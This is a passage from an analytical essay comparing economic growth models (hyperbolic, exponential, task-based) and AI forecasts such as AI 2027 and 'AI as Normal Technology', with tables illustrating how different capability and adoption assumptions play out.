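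In Roodman's simulations from 2019, the median date of the explosion is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The range accounts for random shocks and imprecise estimates, but not for the possibility that the equation is wrong. Roodman found signs that the equation is wrong. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the paths he simulated from earlier data. Output was also surprisingly high in 1870 and 1913, and has been surprisingly low since 1990.

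With Roodman's estimate of b, about 0.55, the growth-rate formula implies that a divergence in 2047 would require growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019. Actual growth since 2000 had averaged only about 3.7%. Keeping the same b but starting from the actual rate would move the divergence to around 2070.

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), the economist Robin Hanson instead described history as three periods of ordinary exponential growth, each more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. World output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming. In his preferred model, the doubling time for industry is 6.3 years. The economy was actually doubling about every 15 years, which he explains by a slow transition that was still under way.

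Hanson's model missed the data by 1.7% on average, while the best hyperbola missed by 10% and went to infinity in 2004. But his model has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has at most three, which explains some of the better fit. As a harder test, he fitted two versions to data up to 1900 and used them to predict growth in the twentieth century. One version predicted a 35-fold increase, close to the actual 37-fold, but the version he prefers predicted a 22-fold increase.

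Hanson modeled long-run growth as a series of exponentials. He calculated that if the next jump in the growth rate matched the earlier ones, the economy would double every couple of weeks. He based this on only three earlier jumps, and for one of them he had to compare human hunters with the growth of animal brains over hundreds of millions of years. The timing is even less certain. His preferred model put the next transition in 1976, 1996 or 2072, depending on which earlier period he used as the guide.

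In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel found almost no evidence that growth before the Industrial Revolution followed a hyperbola. Most ancient population figures are extremely unreliable. As far as he could tell, Kremer's numbers for 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel considers it at least as plausible that growth sped up once, in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, without continuing any older trend.

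Changing one of Kremer's population estimates is enough to turn apparent acceleration into a slowdown. On his figures, population grew by 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and by 0.061% a year from then until 1500. If there were 255 million people in AD 1 instead of 170 million, the rates become 0.042% and 0.034%. Kremer's appendix reproduces estimates for about that date that range from 133 million to 300 million.

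Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, accepted this in a reply but did not change his mind. He argued that growth has accelerated fairly continuously since 1500, the period with the best data. Kremer's table supports him, since the growth rate rose in most of its periods between 1650 and 1960. But a single transition lasting several centuries could produce the same rise.

In the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether b equals 1, but that any b above zero still leads to infinity, only later. He agreed that growth may speed up in episodes, and gave significant weight to the possibility that these episodes are all in the past.

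The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than the smooth curves suggest. Growth is far faster than it was a thousand years ago, and it rose for centuries after 1500, but nobody can tell from the older data whether this was one long acceleration or one large change. Cold Takes' *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* points out that if it was one large change, another could still follow. A forecaster who accepts that reading can't extrapolate from a long-run trend and needs some other reason to expect a new jump.

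### Why the acceleration stopped

Slate Star Codex's *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019) plots how long the world economy took to double. For most of history, the doubling times shrink along a trend line that would reach zero early in the twenty-first century, but they stop following it around 1960.

Kremer's theory can explain this, because it depends on extra output supporting a larger population. In rich societies, people still produced ideas that raised output, but the extra output no longer led to faster population growth, because parents chose to have fewer children as incomes rose. Demographers call this change the demographic transition. Kremer built it into a fuller version of his model, in which rising income eventually slows population growth without famine or collapse.

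The most advanced economies provide the strongest evidence against acceleration. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that their output per person has grown at a constant rate for about 150 years. Electric power, cars and computers all arrived in that time, and none produced a lasting speed-up. Extending this trend gives ordinary exponential growth of roughly 2% a year.

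One would expect steady growth if ideas get harder to find and the number of researchers keeps rising. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, wrote the research equation as A′ = gpA^φ, with φ below 1. The growth rate of technology, A, then settles at n/(1 − φ), where n is the population growth rate. If φ is 0.5 and population grows by 1% a year, technology improves by 2% a year for as long as population keeps growing. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, by one of Roodman's colleagues, argues that models of this kind are consistent with both parts of the record. They give faster-than-exponential growth while output feeds back into population, and a constant growth rate once that feedback stops.

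This explanation preserves the theory but weakens the case for Roodman's date, because his equation assumes that the old loop still operates, and on this account it ended decades ago. The same equation also implies that if population peaks in 2084 and then shrinks, n turns negative and technology gradually stops improving. Jones explored that possibility in later work, in which living standards level off because there are too few people to come up with new ideas. Without AI or some other substitute for researchers, his model therefore leads to something close to an S-curve.

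### How AI could reconnect the loop

People do not automatically have more children as their country gets richer, but a company with more money can build more computers. If AI systems could do the work of researchers and other workers, higher output would again lead to more workers, this time AI systems, and they would raise output further. Davidson's report examines whether this could cause explosive growth by 2100, which he defines as growth in world output of more than 30% a year. At 30%, world output would double about every two years and eight months.

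A numerical example from Roodman shows how the loop accelerates growth. Suppose an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If investment doubles labour, capital and skills, output doubles. If technology doubles as well, each input is also twice as productive, so output quadruples. Investment can then quadruple too, adding 4 units to each input instead of 1. Each input rises from 2 units to 6, and output rises ninefold, to 36. If technology stayed fixed or labour could not grow, growth would not keep accelerating in this way.

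Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu made a similar case in 2023, arguing that AI workers could multiply much faster than people and that a rapid switch to automation would itself bring a burst of growth. They considered nine counterarguments, from regulation to shortages of physical inputs, and thought most of them unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could replace human labour broadly, but that high confidence in it was unjustified.

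Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a summary of Davidson's report, also argues that even people who trust no model should assign some probability to another acceleration in growth, because growth has sped up greatly in the past and economists do not fully understand why. That seems right, though the argument does not establish how high the probability should be.

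The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* calls the forecasts by Davidson and by Erdil and Besiroglu a trivial consequence of "knife-edge" assumptions. Once AI replaces all labour, output depends only on things that people can accumulate, such as machines and chips. If output is proportional to K^α, where K is the total of these things, and a fixed share of output is reinvested, then K′ = aK^α, which is the hyperbolic equation with b = α − 1. If α is slightly above 1, K becomes infinite on a fixed date, but if α is slightly below 1, its growth rate falls over time.

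The objection is correct about infinite growth, but it is a much weaker argument against rapid growth. Suppose the stock of machines starts out growing by 10% a year.

| α | Growth rate after 50 years | Stock after 50 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 8% | 87 times as large | Growth fades towards zero |
| 1.00 | 10% | 148 times as large | Growth stays at 10% |
| 1.05 | 13% | 315 times as large | Infinite in year 200 |

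All three paths would transform the economy within a lifetime. They differ mainly much later, when other limits would have intervened. The starting rate matters more over the first decades, and it depends on how quickly an automated economy could build a copy of itself. That speed depends as much on I-beams, power stations and chip factories as on software. If building a copy took thirty years, the economy would grow by only about 2.3% a year.

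### The tasks that AI cannot do

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones gave the main argument against an explosion in growth in a paper that first appeared in 2017. They treated production as a set of tasks that depend on one another. Farming became far more productive over two centuries, but people can eat only so much, so it shrank to a small part of the economy and further gains in farming added little to overall growth. Growth then depended on the tasks that were hard to improve. The tasks AI does best could shrink as a share of the economy in the same way.

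In the simplest version, each unit of output needs a fixed amount of every kind of work, and workers whose tasks AI takes over move to the remaining ones. If AI makes a share s of the work m times as productive, output rises by a factor of

1/(1 − s + s/m)

However much faster automated work becomes, the work that remains limits the total gain. If a share s of all work is automated, output can rise by a factor of at most 1/(1 − s), which is tenfold for 90% and a hundredfold for 99%. A tenfold increase is still very large, but the growth rate depends on how quickly automation proceeds. Spread over twenty years, the increase would mean growth of about 12% a year, and over a century about 2.3%.

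There may be no limit if people can easily replace scarce human services with abundant machine-made ones, because the remaining tasks then matter less. The economist William Nordhaus used this idea to test whether an "economic singularity" was approaching. If computing easily replaced other inputs, its share of spending should rise as it became cheaper, and capital's share of income and productivity growth should both increase. His tests suggested that the singularity was not near. But his data came from before generative AI, when computers could replace only a narrow range of human work, so his results apply better to that technology than to its successors.

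More recently, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti applied the same reasoning to both goods and research. They calibrated their model to the history of automation in the United States. In it, machines gradually take over tasks, including finding new ideas. Growth accelerates, but slowly and over many decades, because the least automated tasks hold back the rest. That result depends on machines continuing to take over tasks one at a time, as they did in the past. Supporters of the explosive view expect AI to be different because one general system might learn most of the remaining tasks within a few years.

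A factory that runs without human workers would be stronger evidence for that expectation than another high score on a programming test. Fast progress in AI research alone would not settle the question, because research also needs experiments, and goods need materials and energy.

### A hyperbola has to end too

Because nothing physical becomes infinite, Roodman reads the infinity in his model as a sign that the model stops being accurate before that date, much as Newton's equations fail near the speed of light. Delays in the spread of new technology would keep output finite, and a minimum training time would have the same effect in AI research. When he added natural resources that a growing economy uses up, output in his simulation shot up and then crashed. Levelling off is therefore only one way hyperbolic growth could end.

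Energy use gives a rough estimate of how much more the economy can grow. People use about 20 terawatts, and the Earth intercepts roughly 174,000 terawatts of sunlight, so energy use could double about thirteen more times before reaching that limit. If output and energy use rose together, an economy that doubled every nineteen years would get there in about 250 years, and one growing 30% a year would get there in about 35. Greater efficiency could raise the limit on output, while waste heat or a shortage of land could make it much lower. Hanson makes a similar point about the growth mode he thinks could come next. Even if output doubled only every two years and the mode lasted twenty doublings, it would end in forty years.

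Both sides can therefore expect an S-curve in the end. They disagree about how many doublings remain and how long each will take. In 1960 the fit to two thousand years of population data was excellent, with no sign of a ceiling. But if the current projection is right, world population had fewer than two doublings left at that point.

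## What kind of AI transition does each view describe?

The arguments so far lead to five views of AI's future: continued exponential growth, an early ceiling, a ceiling far above human ability, a long delay followed by a surge, and hyperbolic acceleration. The table below gives an illustrative timeline for each, using simple assumptions chosen to show how the views differ.

Capability is measured by the 50% time horizon, which starts at one working week and at first doubles every six months. The early ceiling is 8 weeks, and the high ceiling is a million weeks, or 20,000 working years, roughly what a company of 20,000 people does in a year. Under hyperbolic acceleration, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Use is the share of all work that AI does, starting from about 2%. Output is measured relative to a world without AI and set at the limit given earlier, 1/(1 − s), where s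 is AI's share of the work.

| View (illustration only) | Quantity | After 2 years | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued exponential | Capability | 16 weeks | 21,000 years | More work than humanity has ever done |
| | Use | 5% | 40% | 95% |
| | Output | 1.05 times | 1.7 times | 20 times |
| Early ceiling | Capability | 6 weeks | 8 weeks | 8 weeks |
| | Use | 3% | 10% | 15% |
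| | Output | 1.03 times | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| Ceiling far above human ability | Capability | 16 weeks | 10,000 years | 20,000 years |
| | Use | 5% | 40% | 95% |
| | Output | 1.05 times | 1.7 times | 20 times |
| Delay, then surge | Capability | 16 weeks | 10,000 years | 20,000 years |
| | Use | 3% | 10% | 80% |
| | Output | 1.03 times | 1.1 times | 5 times |
| Hyperbolic acceleration | Capability | 29 weeks | Formula infinite since year 5 | – |
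| | Use | 10% | 95% | 100% |
| | Output | 1.1 times | 20 times | Limited by energy and materials |

After two years, output is within about two percentage points under four of the five views. Use and output are the same under the early ceiling and delay views for ten years. AI capabilities under these two views diverge sooner, but after two years they differ only by a factor of about three.

Four well-known depictions of AI's future resemble rows of this table, though none follows a row exactly.

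### Research that speeds itself up

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* comes closest to describing hyperbolic acceleration. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it in April 2025 with four co-authors, including Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten. The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company. Through 2026, it relies heavily on straight-line trends in computing, algorithms and benchmark scores. After that, AI systems do so much of OpenBrain's research that progress accelerates. The table combines the scenario's dates with the speed-ups the project gives for each milestone.

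| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Speed of algorithmic research |
|---|---|---|
| AI matches the best human coder, but faster and cheaply | March 2027 | 4 times normal |
| The same for all AI research tasks | August 2027 | 25 times |
| AI is vastly better than the best human AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 times |
| AI is much better than the best human at every cognitive task | December 2027 | 2,000 times |

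The team dated each step by estimating how long people alone would need, then adjusting for the speed-up from AI. A step that would take people five years takes three months at twenty times the speed. Algorithms supply only about half of AI progress, and computing power keeps growing at its normal pace, so a tenfold speed-up in algorithmic research speeds up overall progress only about fivefold.

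The scenario also allows for limits to progress. In one of its examples, human researchers halve the cost of training a GPT-4-level model every year until they reach diminishing returns and physical limits after five to ten years. AI researchers working 100 times as fast would complete the same S-curve in 18 to 37 days.

The evidence for the scenario includes METR's time horizons, about 25 tabletop exercises and Kokotajlo's forecasting record. In 2021 he predicted training runs costing $100 million and American controls on chip exports. The team considered 2027 the most likely single year for the scenario's main events, but its median dates were later. It also thought progress during 2027 could be up to five times slower or faster. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* advised readers to treat the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

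### How AI 2027 has fared

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on the scenario's numerical measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the progress predicted for the 21 months from publication to the start of 2027 would take 32 months. Coding automation would then slip to late 2027 and superintelligence to mid-2029.

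The average hides large differences between predictions. In the scenario, AI systems score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. The average also depends on the method used, with 58–66% when averaging by category and 75% when averaging the 15 individual predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred averaging by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power.

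The scenario scored only 17% on how much AI speeds up AI research, which the blog Second Thoughts called the most important part of the forecast. Kokotajlo replied in the comments that this did not mean progress was only 17% as fast as expected. He said the team had since lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025, and that growth since then had been similar to what he expected, but from a lower starting point.

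In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised the scenario's overall grade to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Some of the rise may have come from dropping old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores that the scenario got wrong. They judged that the scenario was wrong to predict that China would consolidate its AI projects by mid-2026.

Time horizons now look further behind the team's forecast. Through 2025, the 80% horizon had kept pace with a central trajectory from the team's model, which reaches about three working weeks by the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was a little over an hour in February, so reaching three weeks by December would have required a doubling about every six weeks. METR's recent doubling time is about 3.6 months, and in November even the 50% horizon was only about a week. METR has changed its tasks, so the comparison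 is rough, but the gap is large.

METR found that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace of progress, but it counted gains from any cause, including extra staff and computing power. The finding is therefore weaker support than it appears for the scenario, which had AI speeding up algorithmic research 1.9 times by the end of 2026.

These grades mostly cover the part of the scenario that extends existing trends. A reader commenting on Second Thoughts described AI 2027 as two stories, one of normal progress until early 2027 and one of a huge break afterwards, and rightly objected that the first doesn't imply the second. Stretching the whole timeline by a constant factor changes the date of the acceleration but still assumes that it will happen.

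Critics have made too much of the team's changing dates. When Kokotajlo's forecasts lengthened, Marcus took this as confirmation, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, that AI with general human-level ability would not arrive in 2027. But lengthening a forecast does not mean the prediction has failed, and the forecasts later shortened again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

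The August update describes one route to such a date. In its simplest model, u is how many times faster engineers work with AI, and u − 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that u was 2 at the time, that u − 1 doubled every five months, and that the automated coder corresponded to a u of 20. The rise in u − 1 from 1 to 19 takes just over four doublings, or 21 months, which gives spring 2028. METR's study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low. Starting from 1.2 delays the date by only about a year, and whether the doubling continues matters much more.

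### Decades of adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* resembles the row with a long delay. They call electricity and the internet "normal" too, so the word does not imply a small effect. They expect AI's effects to take decades because products, habits and institutions change slowly. Their argument does not depend on a ceiling on model performance. In a later guide on their site of the same name, they found it strange that disappointment with GPT-5 had won people over to their view, and suggested that some of these converts had misunderstood it.

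A forecast of "decades" is hard to judge after a year and a half. Individuals took up AI faster than they had the internet, but most still use it for a small part of their work. Revenue can also be read two ways. In the discussion at Second Thoughts, Lifland argued that AI companies' revenue growth should count for much more than anecdotes about firms struggling to use AI. The blog's author replied that about $60 billion a year for OpenAI and Anthropic together was extraordinarily high for such a young technology, but extraordinarily low for models as capable as their benchmark scores suggest. Both observations seem right, and they fit a technology that is spreading quickly but is still far from full use.

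Even some opponents of Narayanan and Kapoor accept their slower view of employment. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens thinks they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognizable in 2035, but argues that gradual early effects do not show that AI is a normal technology.

In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt is more sceptical, predicting that by the end of 2027 AI will not outperform most coders or AI researchers, substantially speed up software projects, or take many jobs outside a few fields. These results would fit either an early ceiling or a long delay. One of AI 2027's authors, replying to Lunt on the forum LessWrong, agreed with most of the predictions as the median case. They would therefore do little to settle the dispute if they came true.

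### Fast discovery and gentle exponentials

Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) starts from "powerful AI". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he defines this partly as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. His main prediction, quoted in *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024), is that such AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years.

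That is roughly a tenfold speed-up. It requires AI far more capable than today's human researchers, but AI doesn't have to follow any particular curve before or after it reaches that level. Amodei expects the effect of greater intelligence to fall somewhere between transforming the world almost at once and adding very little because experiments and social obstacles are so slow. He calls this a "messy admixture" that varies by field. Experiments on living cells take time, for example, but better researchers might need fewer of them.

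The five to ten years begin only when powerful AI arrives, so nobody can check the prediction yet. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of this at around 6% and criticized the lack of intermediate predictions by which to judge Anthropic's progress.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, assumes a continued exponential. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he wrote that "the takeoff has started" but that life was much less strange than one might expect. TechRadar quotes him saying that "the singularity happens bit by bit" and that we are climbing a "long arc of exponential technological progress". TechRadar contrasts this gentle curve with rapid acceleration, but the yearly gains on an exponential curve keep growing.

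Altman is right that an exponential has no moment when everything changes. But people may not find the change gentle, because schools and courts can't keep adapting faster every year. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thezvi objects that Altman is trying to reassure readers even though the default outcome is bad.

Altman's essay also predicted that AI systems would probably begin to produce new insights in 2026, and that robots that can do tasks in the real world might arrive in 2027. Both predictions are hard to grade because he didn't say which insights or tasks would count. Fortune (2026) reports that by July 2026 he was thinking about what would come after superintelligence, which shows his confidence but isn't evidence that the curve will continue.

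### Does an S-curve mean a mild outcome?

An S-curve in capability implies a mild transition only if its ceiling is low. In the first table, use and output are the same for thirty years whether capability keeps growing exponentially or levels off far above human ability. In the second case, AI can already do almost all existing work by the time capability levels off.

An S-curve in one quantity can even produce an exponential in another. Suppose the share of coding work that AI does follows a logistic curve towards 100%, and AI does its share instantly. The speed-up is then 1/(1 − s). Substituting the logistic formula s = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is time, gives

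speed-up = 1 + e^x

The speed-up minus one is an exact exponential, as in Kokotajlo's simple model. The table shows four doublings.

| Doublings of (speed-up − 1) | Share of coding done by AI | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 times |
| 1 | 67% | 3 times |
| 2 | 80% | 5 times |
| 3 | 89% | 9 times |
| 4 | 94% | 17 times |

Engineers would see progress accelerate even as the share of coding tasks AI can do rose more slowly. If that share levelled off at 90%, the speed-up could never exceed tenfold. Lifland and colleagues instead give their logistic curve a ceiling above 100%, because they think AI will eventually be able to do every coding task. The speed-up then grows faster than exponentially. A small difference in the ceiling therefore determines whether the same S-shaped curve leads to a modest speed-up or an explosive one.

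### When slow effects become evidence

Small early effects are weak evidence against a large transition, because a delayed technology and a failed one look alike at first. Suppose someone considers delay and failure equally likely. They think there is a 95% chance of seeing small effects in the first few years if AI is failing, and a 90% chance if it is only delayed. Seeing small effects should then raise their estimate of failure only from 50% to 51%.

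The longer effects stay small, the stronger the evidence of failure. If they are still small after twenty years, and the chance of that under the theory of delay was only 30%, the estimated probability of failure rises from 50% to 76%. This calculation is possible only if supporters of the theory say how long the delay should last.

Second Thoughts argues that the explosive and slower views make similar predictions until AI is roughly as capable as people in all areas. Lifland replied that useful evidence will appear earlier, but that people will have to look for it carefully. Research speed would be useful evidence because the views directly disagree about it. A strong programming benchmark score is less useful because Narayanan and Kapoor can accept rapid progress on benchmarks.

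### What makes a scenario checkable

A detailed scenario is almost certain to get something wrong. If it makes ten independent claims, each with an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 11%. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland acknowledges that vague statements are more likely to be true, but thinks specific hypotheses are valuable even when each is unlikely. Readers should therefore grade each part separately, which they can do only if the writer names a quantity and a way to measure it. AI 2027 mostly did so, but choosing the right measure was still difficult. Its biggest numerical error was in its forecast of public attention to AI, and its team now wonders whether they picked the wrong survey.

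The writer also has to specify a lag between capability and use, and either give a ceiling or say that none will matter before a certain date. The AI Futures Project's revenue model has no lag, so revenue responds to capability at once. The leading AI company's revenue has so far grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, though the team expects slower growth from now on, with a median estimate of five- to sevenfold a year at present. Current growth rates can't test the no-lag assumption well, because if capability rises steadily, a fixed lag delays use without changing how fast it grows. The lag becomes visible when capability growth speeds up or slows down and use follows later.

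A forecast that gives values for intermediate dates should include a range for each value and state any conditions that apply. Since August, for example, the AI 2027 team has forecast what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. This condition separates technical limits from political choices, but it also makes a missed forecast harder to interpret. If a milestone comes late after companies or governments have paused development, readers will have to estimate how much of the delay the pause caused.

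A supporter of the slower view could meet these requirements by forecasting that the share of American work hours involving AI, 6.3% in mid-2026, will stay below 15% through 2029, even if time horizons pass one year, and will exceed 40% by 2045. A share of 25% in 2029 would count against the predicted delay, and 15% in 2045 against the predicted surge.
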